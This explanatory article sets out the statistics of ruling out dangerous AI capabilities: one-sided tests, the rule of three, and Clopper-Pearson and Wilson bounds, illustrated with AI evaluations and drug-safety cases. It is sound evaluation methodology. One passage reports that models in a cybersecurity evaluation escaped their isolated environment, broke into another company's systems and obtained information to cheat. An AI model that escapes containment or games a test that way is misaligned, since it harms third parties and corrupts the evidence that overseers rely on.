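# Confidence bounds and trial counts for ruling out a dangerous AI capability

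## What a capability test counts and what ruling out means

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The evaluator gives the model a set of problems and counts how many it solves. A count of zero, or close to it, is hard to interpret. The model may be incapable, or it may succeed one time in twenty and have failed every attempt in the test. If the test meets certain conditions, the evaluator can use statistics to calculate an upper bound on the true success rate after a run of failures.

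The example used throughout is invented. A developer wants to know whether its new model can break into corporate networks. Its staff build 30 practice networks, each with a hidden file that an intruder can read only after taking full control. The model gets one try at each network and retrieves none of the files, so it scores 0 out of 30.

Each practice network is a task, meaning one problem set to the model with a rule for deciding whether the model solved it. Here, the model solves the task if it produces the contents of the file. An attempt is one run of the model at one task, and the suite is all 30 tasks. A trial is the unit counted in the statistics. It can be an attempt, a task or a whole testing campaign, so anyone who reports a number of trials has to name the unit. With one attempt per task, the number of trials, n, is 30 whether the unit is an attempt or a task. If the staff had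 run every task ten times, they would have 300 attempts but still 30 tasks.

Developers count test results differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from the developers' own documents. OpenAI's result is based on repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's is based on the number of tasks solved within 30 attempts each. Google's also treats a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but the number of attempts ranges from 5 to 30 depending on the task. None of these results can be put directly into a formula for independent trials. A "0%" reported without the underlying counts is even less usable, because one success in 300 also rounds to 0%.

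The success rate, p, is the probability that a trial of the stated kind succeeds. In the example, it is the chance that the model, with the tools and instructions the staff gave it, breaks into a practice network of this kind in one try. The staff cannot observe p directly, but their result of 0 successes in 30 trials is evidence about it. The trials are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others. They would not be independent if breaking into each of the 30 networks required finding the same software flaw, because a model that cannot find that flaw would fail every trial for the same reason. The example assumes that the networks differ enough for the trials to be independent.

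The last term is the threshold, p0, the success rate that the developer wants to show the model is below. Suppose the company sets it at 5% because it has decided that a model that gets into fewer than one such network in twenty needs no special safeguards. That decision is a judgement about risk and can't be derived statistically.

### Why developers and regulators want the negative claim

Leading developers publish safety frameworks in which their duties depend on what a model can do. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model is acceptable to deploy if the company judges that it has reached none of the listed capability levels, because it should then lack what a severe-risk scenario requires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind typically uses capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks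 a capability and so needs no mitigations. The paper calls this an "inability" safety case, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In Europe, developers who sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards each tier would require, so someone has to decide whether a model has reached the next tier.

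A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may have to restrict its work on the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model at the "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026 the company found that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a coming model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then used isolated test environments, monitored every agentic use of the model, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls. The company took these steps before it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, a conclusion it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

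Ruling out a dangerous capability is also getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests do not show that it is high.

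These capability levels are described in words, not as success rates. OpenAI's Critical level, for instance, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Somebody has to translate such a description into a test criterion, such as a p0 of 5% on 30 practice networks, and defend that translation. Shah and colleagues include this step in their method by mapping each capability threshold to a measurable score.

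### What one success shows, and one failure does not

If the model had broken into network 17, we would know that it can break into such a network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on capability, meaning that the model can do at least this much. A failure is less conclusive because it shows only that the model did not break in on this attempt, with these tools and these instructions.

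The success must be genuine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts. A solved task in such a run is no evidence that the model can do that task, though it is rather strong evidence that the model can escape isolation and break into other systems. This is why evaluators usually require a verified success, meaning one that somebody has checked and preferably reproduced.

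A single failed attempt can easily mislead an auditor about whether a model has a capability. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of AI agents on workplace software tasks and records whether each run did damage. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs. The outcome counted here is damage rather than a demonstrated capability, but the same calculation applies. If 5 in 32 is the true rate, an auditor who ran the task once would see no damage 84% of the time. Eight runs, the number that many other tasks in the same batch received, would all show no damage about 26% of the time.

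The asymmetry applies only to whether a model can do something at all. When the question is how often, finding no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than finding one, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% on a test of 520 prompts. A result with no harmful outputs is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate. One harmful output also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If both rates are a tenth as high, one harmful output is the stronger evidence. It favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5, while finding none favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. A negative claim therefore has to name a rate, because zero successes are informative about common events but nearly worthless as evidence about rare ones.

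### The negative claim as a one-sided test

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame the negative claim as a standard hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the starting assumption that the model is at or above the threshold (p ≥ p0). The alternative is that it is below the threshold (p < p0). The evaluator may assert the alternative only if the data would be improbable under the null. The test is one-sided because the only departure from the null that matters is a rate below p0.

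If the true success rate is p, one trial fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator computes this probability at p0, the lowest rate under the null, because zero successes are most probable there. The result, (1 − p0)^n, is the p-value that *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives for zero successes. If it is at most 5%, the evaluator rejects the null at the 5% level.

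A model with a success rate of exactly 5% would fail on all 30 practice networks with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the developer cannot claim that p is below 5%. For a threshold of 10%, the probability is 0.9^30, or about 4.2%, and the developer can claim that p is below 10%. Failing to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% threshold does not show that p is above 5%, but under the rule the developer chose, an undecided case counts as not cleared. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in August.

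The 5% level caps the rate of one kind of error, false clearance, in which a model passes even though its true success rate is at or above the threshold. The test clears any such model at most 5% of the time.

An evaluator who reports "we found no evidence of the capability" has reversed the burden of proof. They started from the hypothesis that the model lacks the capability and failed to refute it, which is easy to do with too little testing. The table gives the probability that a model solves no tasks, for several true success rates and suite sizes, with one attempt per task.

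| True success rate | 1 task | 10 tasks | 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.1% |

In every row, the smallest suite is the most likely to yield "no evidence", so a developer that wanted this result would have an incentive to test as little as possible. Under the one-sided test, the developer would have an incentive to test more, because a small suite cannot reject the null hypothesis. With one task and a threshold of 5%, for example, the p-value is 95%.

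*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls the trap an "empty-tail artifact" and includes an example from its own experiments, in which a model's tools failed at random at preset rates. At the three rarest rates, the first analysis found no tool failures in 90 groups of trials because the groups were too small for such rare failures to turn up. The study's original hypothesis had predicted a sharp drop in the model's response at those same rates, and on the summary curve the missing data looked exactly like that drop. Kaur finds a precedent in early drug approvals, when the absence of observed harm in small trials was taken as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators came to require trials large enough to detect the harm.

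### Why the usual error bar fails at zero

The standard advice for evaluations in general is to report an error bar with the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving each score's standard error, which measures how much the score would vary across fresh sets of questions. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve.

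The true p is unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed rate in its place. For a model that solved 15 of the 30 tasks, this gives √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 percentage points, which is reasonable. For a model that solved none, it gives √(0 × 1/30), which is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken at face value, this means the model can never succeed, and the result would be the same after three failures or even one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) calls this collapse "clearly not right". If the true rate were 5%, the real standard error would be 4 points, but the formula gives zero because it estimates the spread from results that don't vary. The bootstrap, a common substitute that redraws samples from the evaluator's own results, fails in the same way because every sample drawn from 30 zeros is 30 zeros.

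The formula still fails when there is a single success. One solved task in 30 gives an interval from about −3% to 10%, which includes impossible negative probabilities. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the method on simulated evaluations with known true rates. They found that even with 100 questions, only 92.5% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate.

### What a 95% upper bound means

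An upper bound replaces the error bar. It is the lowest threshold that the one-sided test could have excluded. For zero successes in 30 trials, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. The evaluator can reject "p is at or above p0" at the 5% level exactly when the 95% upper bound does not exceed p0, which is why zero successes in 30 trials ruled out a success rate of 10% or more but not one of 5% or more.

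The 95% describes the procedure. If we repeated the whole exercise many times (run 30 trials, count the successes, compute the bound), at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the model's true success rate. It does not follow that this rate has a 95% probability of being below 9.5%.

If 1,000 models with a true success rate of exactly 10% each take the suite, about 42 will solve nothing and get a bound of 9.5%, which is wrong. The other 958 will solve at least one task and get higher bounds, all of them right, so coverage is about 96%, which satisfies the procedure's guarantee. If the 1,000 models instead cannot break into anything, they all score zero and get the same 9.5% bound, which is right every time. A developer whose model scores 0 out of 30 does not know which population the model came from. Among models with that score, the share for which the bound holds can be anywhere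 from 0% to 100%, depending on what sort of models people test.

Turning the result into a probability about this particular model requires a view of how likely the various success rates were before the test. Bayesian statistics combines that view with the result to produce a credible interval, which does have the meaning that people tend to read into a confidence interval. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often confuse the two.

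The 9.5% figure is an upper bound on the success rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may well be zero. The bound applies only to the trial as the developer defined it, which was one try at a network of this kind with these tools. An intruder who gives the same model better software and fifty tries at one target is running a different trial, whose success rate the developer has not measured.

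## The upper bound after zero successes and the rule of three

If the success rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this probability falls to 5%. For the developer's 30 failures, the probability is 21% if p is 5% and 4% if p is 10%. It falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the upper bound is 9.5%.

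To find it, set the probability of n failures equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The second line takes the nth root of both sides. The 30th root of 0.05 is about 0.905, so the bound for 30 trials is 0.095, or 9.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small first trials of treatments in patients, derives the same formula, 1 − α^(1/n), for any error level α the researcher will accept.

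The trials must be independent, and the evaluator must fix their number before seeing any outcomes. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) states both conditions when it applies the formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. Suppose the developer ignored the second condition and ran fresh batches of 30 trials until one batch contained no successes. A model with a 10% success rate has no successes in a single batch 4% of the time, but it has at least one such batch in ten 35% of the time. The 9.5% bound computed from the batch with no successes would therefore provide little assurance.

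### The rule of three

A 30th root is hard to compute mentally, so most people use the approximation 3/n, which follows from the same equation. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −ln 20 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p (at p = 0.05, it is −0.0513). Replacing ln(1 − p) with −p gives np ≈ 2.996, so p is approximately 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

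Both approximations raise the bound. Because −ln(1 − p) is always a little larger than p, 2.996/n is already above the exact bound, and rounding 2.996 to 3 raises it slightly more. An evaluator who uses 3/n therefore never reports a bound that is too low.

| Trials, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | 3/n is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% | 12% |
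| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% | 3% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1% |

The last column gives the rule's error as a percentage of the exact bound. This error is roughly 150/n percent. With 30 trials it hardly matters, unless the threshold falls between the two bounds. After 59 failures, for example, a developer can claim that p is below 5% using the exact formula but not using 3/n, which is slightly above 5%. With very few trials the rule breaks down. After two failures it gives an upper bound of 150%, while the exact bound is 78%.

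Statisticians have proposed replacements for the rule of three. In a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Richard Browne recommended 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound from three trials upwards. From 4 trials up to about 135, though, it is slightly too low, which makes the evidence against a capability look stronger than it is. Browne also misprinted the exact formula, writing 0.95 where it should have 0.05. With 30 trials, the misprinted formula gives a bound of 0.17%, more than fifty times too low. The statisticians Browne was responding to corrected the formula and said that people with computers no longer need rules they can remember. That is fair for a published evaluation, where the exact bound takes one line of code, but the rule of three is still handy for checking somebody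 else's number.

### Where the rule came from

Nobody seems to know who first used the rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, finds it in the medical literature as early as 1975. It became well known through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" They called a result with no observed harm a "zero numerator", because the fraction of patients harmed has a zero on top. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

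Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell another of their examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients who received it, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The report therefore can't show that the new agent is safer, or even that it is as safe. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time.

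Twelve years later, keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a short article in the *BMJ*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied 3/n to well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, which corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that calling such an operation the method of choice based on a single series was premature or even irresponsible.

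In 1997 Jovanovic and Levy examined the rule of three in *The American Statistician*. According to Winkler and colleagues, they used a Bayesian approach that initially treats all success rates as equally likely, and derived 3/(n + 1). For the developer's 30 trials this gives 9.7%, which is closer to the exact 9.5% than the original rule's 10%. Like the original rule, it never falls below the exact bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reports that Jovanovic and Zalenski, also in 1997, recommended exact intervals and the rule of three to emergency physicians.

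AI researchers now use the rule for the same purpose. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer networks, uses 3/n to plan its tests. Its designers calculate that they need a few hundred damage-free runs in each test condition to claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

The 3 in the rule is for a one-sided 95% bound. For an error level α, the constant is ln(1/α), so it is 2.3 for a 90% bound and exactly twice that, 4.6, for a 99% bound.

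| Standard | Approximate bound | Exact bound after 0 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% upper bound | 2.3/n | 7.4% |
| 95% upper bound | 3/n | 9.5% |
| Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | 3.7/n | 11.6% |
| 99% upper bound | 4.6/n | 14.2% |

The 3.7 causes most of the confusion. A two-sided 95% interval has a lower and an upper end, and the usual method allows a 2.5% chance of error at each. After zero successes the lower end is 0%, which can't be wrong because no success rate is below zero. The software still computes the upper end with an error level of 2.5%, which gives a constant of ln 40, or 3.69. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for the statistics program Prism, states that the program's "95%" interval therefore has 97.5% confidence. A user who wants a 95% upper bound has to request a "90%" interval.

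A rule-out claim needs the one-sided bound. The claim is false only if p is at or above p0, so the whole 5% allowance for error belongs on that side. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, a guide for statisticians, matches a two-sided 95% interval with a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. An evaluator who announces a 5% test and then uses the two-sided interval is therefore applying a stricter test than the one announced. After 30 failures in 30 trials, the one-sided upper bound is 9.5% and the two-sided one is 11.6%. If the developer's threshold were 10%, the model would pass only with the one-sided bound.

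This mistake is the safer one, since it only leads the evaluator to withhold a claim that the data support. The opposite mistake, presenting a 90% bound of 7.4% as a 95% bound, would clear models too easily. An evaluator may have good reasons to demand 97.5% confidence, but readers need to know which standard the evaluator chose, and many reports leave it unclear.

*No Task Fails Every Time*, the audit of agents on workplace software, gives an interval of 0 to 36.9% for tasks with no damage in 8 runs, and 0 to 20.6% for 16 runs. These are correct two-sided intervals, but the one-sided bounds are 31.2% and 17.1%. A one-sided bound of 20.6% would correspond to only 13 runs without damage. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, reports that zero safety aborts in 100 test episodes bounds the abort rate at 3.6%, and that zero in 300 bounds it at 1.2%. It labels both "95%".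 The one-sided bounds are 2.95% and 0.99%, so for 300 episodes without an abort, only the one-sided bound puts the abort rate below 1%. Kaur uses the one-sided limit, which is 0.57% for no harmful outputs in 520 prompts.

People can overlook which limit the software has printed, even when the output labels it. Cox (2008), in *binominal, excact?*, replies to a post on the mailing list for the statistics program Stata in which Ronan Conroy explains the rule of three and then has Stata compute the limit for zero events in 1,000. Stata prints 3.7 per 1,000, with a footnote that this is a one-sided 97.5% limit. The rule of three gives 3 per 1,000. Conroy calls the result "close enough", and for many purposes it is, but the results differ because the rule of three approximates a one-sided 95% limit, not because the approximation is inaccurate.

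Limits with the same label can also come from different methods. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a 2024 evaluation of whether Google's Gemini 1.0 models could spread copies of themselves reported a one-sided 97.5% limit from a Bayesian calculation. That limit describes what to believe about the success rate given a prior belief, so it doesn't cap the rate of false clearance as the bounds in this section do.

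A reader can tell which limit a report has used by subtracting the reported bound from 1 and raising the result to the power n. This gives 5% for a one-sided 95% bound and 2.5% for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The 36.9% bound after 8 runs gives 0.631^8, or 2.5%, so it is the two-sided limit. Comparing the bound with 3/n is less reliable when n is small. For 8 runs, 3/n is 37.5%, which is so close to 36.9% that the two-sided limit could be mistaken for a slightly more exact version of the one-sided one.

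### Common misreadings

If a model fails to break into any of 30 networks, 3/n gives an upper bound of about 10% on its success rate. This bound is not an estimate of the success rate, because it depends on how much testing the developer has done as much as on the model. After a single failure the exact bound is 95%, but that failure is no reason to think the model succeeds 95% of the time. If the developer tests the same model on 300 networks and it fails on all of them, the bound drops to 1%, though the model hasn't changed.

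When a side effect turns up only after a medicine is on sale, drug regulators' guidance uses 3/n from the earlier trials to assign it a frequency. The drug-safety review warns that this can make a side effect that the trials didn't detect look more common than it is. If the trials had 300 patients, the rule gives a frequency of up to 1 in 100, however rare the side effect really is.

Using the bound as an estimate is not always cautious, either. Smith, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, had a newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive in an experimental screening programme. She was the first to do so, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so the chance that Casey had it depended heavily on the test's false-alarm rate. If that rate were the upper bound of 3/13,000, her chance of having the disorder would be under 2%. Winkler and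 colleagues combined the screening record with what medical experts knew about the test and settled on a rate of 1 in 14,000, which puts her chance at 5.3%. Using the upper bound would therefore have understated her risk.

The true success rate can be higher than 3/n, although Eypasch and colleagues label 3/n the "maximum risk". A higher rate is unlikely to produce zero successes, but it can. For example, a model with a success rate of 15% would fail all 30 trials about once in every 130 tests.

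The chance that the model will succeed on the next trial is p, which the developer still doesn't know, and not the upper bound, as some readers assume. The bound also doesn't mean that the model will keep failing. A model with a 2% success rate has a 55% chance of failing all 30 trials, and a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 30.

Some authors have made the related mistake of reasoning that, because 3/n times n is 3, three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in the next n trials after zero events in the first n. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that 3 is a limit on the average number of events, not on the number in a particular run. If the developer's model had a true success rate equal to its 9.5% bound, it would average just under three successes per 30 trials, but it would get more than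 three about 32% of the time. Tuyl and colleagues put the confidence level for the limit of three events between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a limit of four instead.

Reporting only the observed success rate can also hide large differences in the evidence about two models. If one scores 0 out of 30 and another 0 out of 300, a table of results would show 0% for both, and a reader might conclude that they are equally incapable. The first could easily have a true success rate of 5%, since a model with that rate fails 30 times in a row 21% of the time. A 5% rate is practically impossible for the second, because the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about one in five million.

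Ranking the models by their bounds, 9.5% and 0.99%, and calling the second one less capable would be just as wrong. Eypasch and colleagues make this point about surgeons, noting that a small series has a higher bound but that this doesn't mean the operation is more dangerous. A third model that solved 1 task out of 300 would have an upper bound of about 1.6%, far below the first model's 9.5%, even though it is the only one of the three that has broken in. To compare models, an evaluator should give them the same tasks and the same number of attempts, and even then zero successes from both wouldn't show that they are equally capable.

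*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several of its results. Suppose the developer tests ten kinds of attack 30 times each and sees no successes. The ten upper bounds add up to 95%, which suggests that a model trying each attack once might be expected to succeed about once. But that would require all ten success rates to be at their upper bounds, and the chance of 300 failures would then be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

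## Clopper-Pearson and Wilson bounds after a few successes

The rule of three stops applying as soon as the model succeeds once. Suppose the developer enlarges its suite to 50 practice networks, with one attempt at each, and the model breaks into one of them. The developer can no longer claim that the model lacks the ability, but it may still want to claim that the model rarely succeeds, which requires an upper bound on the success rate that accounts for the one success.

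Statisticians have devised more than a dozen ways to compute a confidence bound. The two that matter most here are the ones C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934 and Edwin Wilson published in 1927. With 50 trials and few successes, their bounds differ by less than one percentage point, but that difference can affect whether a model passes.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Clopper and Pearson's method extends the zero-success bound to any number of successes, k. Their bound is the success rate at which k or fewer successes have a probability of 5%. If X is the number of successes in n independent trials, the equation to solve for p is

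P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05, summing from j = 0 to j = k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials succeed. The sum falls as p rises, so only one value of p solves the equation.

For one success in 50 trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 9.1%. A model with that success rate has a 0.8% chance of no successes and a 4.2% chance of exactly one, which add up to 5%. For two successes, the bound is 12.1%, and the chances of zero, one and two successes are 0.2%, 1.1% and 3.7%. The bound is approximately 3/n after zero successes, 4.75/n after one and 6.3/n after two. These approximations are never below the exact bound.

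Statisticians call this inverting a test, because the bound is again the lowest threshold that the one-sided test could have excluded. Software computes it directly as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. This works because each trial can be treated as drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if the number is below p. The model then has k or fewer successes exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is not below p. That number follows the beta distribution, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding p when p is the distribution's 95% quantile. When k is zero, the smallest of the n numbers exceeds p with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives the zero-success bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) uses the same link between the binomial and beta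 distributions to derive both ends of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses this method, computing the beta quantile to decide when a simple model can safely replace a more accurate one. For no unsafe cases among 300, the paper reports a bound of 0.76% at 90% confidence. The bound would be 0.99% at 95% confidence.

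In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the method to harmful text. They sample many responses to a fixed prompt and label each as harmful or harmless. They saw no harmful responses at a low temperature, which makes the output less random. At a higher temperature they saw four, and the bounds jumped. They list these jumps among the method's shortcomings, but a success should move the bound sharply. If the developer had planned 51 networks instead of 50, and the model had broken into only the last one, the bound would be 9.0% rather than 5.8%.

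### Why the coverage is above 95%

People call the Clopper-Pearson method "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. The coverage of its 95% bounds is usually higher than 95% and never lower, whatever the success rate.

The excess arises because successes come in whole numbers. With 50 trials, the three lowest possible bounds are 5.8%, 9.1% and 12.1%. If the true rate is below 5.8%, the bound is always right. If the true rate is 7%, the bound is wrong only when the model solves nothing, which happens 2.7% of the time, so the coverage is 97.3%. As the true rate rises from 5.8% to 9.1%, zero successes become less likely and the coverage climbs from 95% to 99%. Just above 9.1% it drops back to 95%, because a single success now also produces a bound that is too low. A graph of coverage against the true rate therefore has a sawtooth shape.

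*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) plots this pattern for 97.5% upper bounds from 20 trials. Coverage is commonly above 98.5% and sometimes above 99.5%. The excess over 97.5% shrinks as the number of trials grows.

Many statisticians dislike the Clopper-Pearson method. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on coverage of at least the stated level at every true success rate. They add that even then better exact methods exist, but those methods improve the two-sided interval. For example, Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, get less conservative intervals by inverting a single two-sided test rather than two one-sided tests at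 half the error level. A rule-out claim cannot benefit from this change because it needs only a single one-sided test, at the full error level.

After zero successes, no method can give a lower upper bound than Clopper-Pearson and still guarantee 95% coverage. If a method gave 5% instead of 5.8% after 50 failures, its bound would be wrong whenever a model with a true rate of 5.5% failed all 50 trials, which would happen 5.9% of the time. The method's coverage at that rate could be at most 94.1%, regardless of the bounds it gave after one or more successes.

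### Wilson's bound

Wilson's method starts from the same bell curve as the usual error bar, but it takes the standard error at the success rate under test instead of the observed rate. The bound is the value of p that lies exactly z standard errors above the observed rate:

(p − k/n) / √(p(1 − p)/n) = z

For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its larger solution is the upper bound:

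p = [k + z²/2 + z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

When k is zero, the squared equation is p² = z² × p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and collecting terms gives

p = z²/(n + z²)

which is 2.71/(n + 2.71) for a 95% upper bound. With 50 trials this comes to 5.1%. The table compares the two methods. The last column gives the probability that a model whose true rate equals Wilson's bound would do as badly as the model in the test, or worse. For the Clopper-Pearson bound, that probability is 5% by construction.

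| Successes in 50 trials | Clopper-Pearson 95% upper bound | Wilson 95% upper bound | Probability of so few successes at Wilson's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 11.4% | 6.5% |

*Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that Wilson's zero-success formula resembles the rule of three, and counts it as an advantage that Wilson's formula still works with fewer than three trials, where 3/n exceeds 100%. With so few trials, Wilson's upper bound stays below 100% but is much too low. After two failures it is 57%, while the exact bound is 78%. A model with a success rate of 58%, just above Wilson's bound, would fail twice in a row 18% of the time.

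### One-sided Wilson bounds near zero

Suppose the developer's threshold is 5% and it wants to run as few trials as possible, expecting no successes. With the exact method it needs 59 trials, all failures. With Wilson's method it needs only 52, because the upper bound is then 2.71/(52 + 2.71), or 4.95%. But a model with a success rate of exactly 5% fails 52 times in a row with probability 0.95^52, or 6.9%, which is above the 5% limit on false clearance that the developer announced. With 59 trials, that probability is 4.8%.

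The discrepancy comes from approximating the number of successes with a bell curve. A model with a 5% success rate averages 2.6 successes in 52 trials, with a standard deviation of 1.57, so zero successes is 1.65 standard deviations below the average. A bell curve has 4.9% of its area at least that far below its centre, which is just under the 5% limit. But counts of a rare event don't follow a bell curve, because they cannot go below zero and so bunch up near it and tail off to the right.

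Statisticians call this lopsidedness skewness, and it does more harm to one-sided bounds than to two-sided intervals. Brown and colleagues explain that most of the error in a two-sided interval comes from counts being whole numbers, while in a one-sided interval the error from skewness can be larger. Liu and Kott's *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) says that good one-sided intervals can be even harder to construct because of skewness. Cai, one of Brown's co-authors, studied one-sided intervals in 2005 and found that the coverage of Wilson's can fall well below the stated level. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), Cai's remedy was to correct the one-sided bound from the usual error bar, using a finer approximation to the binomial distribution.

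Checking only the total error of a two-sided interval can hide an upper bound that is too low too often. For a model with a 5% success rate and 52 trials, the 90% two-sided Wilson interval is meant to have a 5% error at each end. Its upper end is too low 6.9% of the time and its lower end is too high 4.5% of the time. The total error is 11.4%, which looks close to the intended 10%. Garthwaite and colleagues note that, in general, researchers usually plot two-sided coverage, where Wilson's method looks better because errors at the two ends partly cancel.

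Whether Wilson's upper bound is too low or too high near zero depends on the confidence level. This explains why Garthwaite and colleagues describe the bound as a little conservative at low success rates, and why *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) finds that the standard Wilson interval covers too often near zero. After zero successes in many trials, Wilson's bound is about z²/n and the exact one is about ln(1/α)/n, where α is the allowed error. For a 95% upper bound the two constants are 2.71 and 3.00, so Wilson's bound is too low. At 97.5%, the level of the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, they are 3.84 and 3.69, so it is slightly too high. At 99.5% they are 6.63 and 5.30, so the excess is larger. For 50 trials, Garthwaite and colleagues calculate a bound of 7.1% with both methods at 97.5%, and 11.7% with Wilson's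 method against the exact 10.1% at 99.5%.

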